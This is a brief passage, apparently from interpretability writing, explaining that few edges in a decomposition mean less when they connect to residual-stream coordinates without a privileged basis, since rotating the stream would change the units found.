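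But having few edges means less here than in a model that was sparse from the start. The edges on the residual stream side lead to coordinates with no built-in meaning, so the same procedure would find different units if the stream were rotated.
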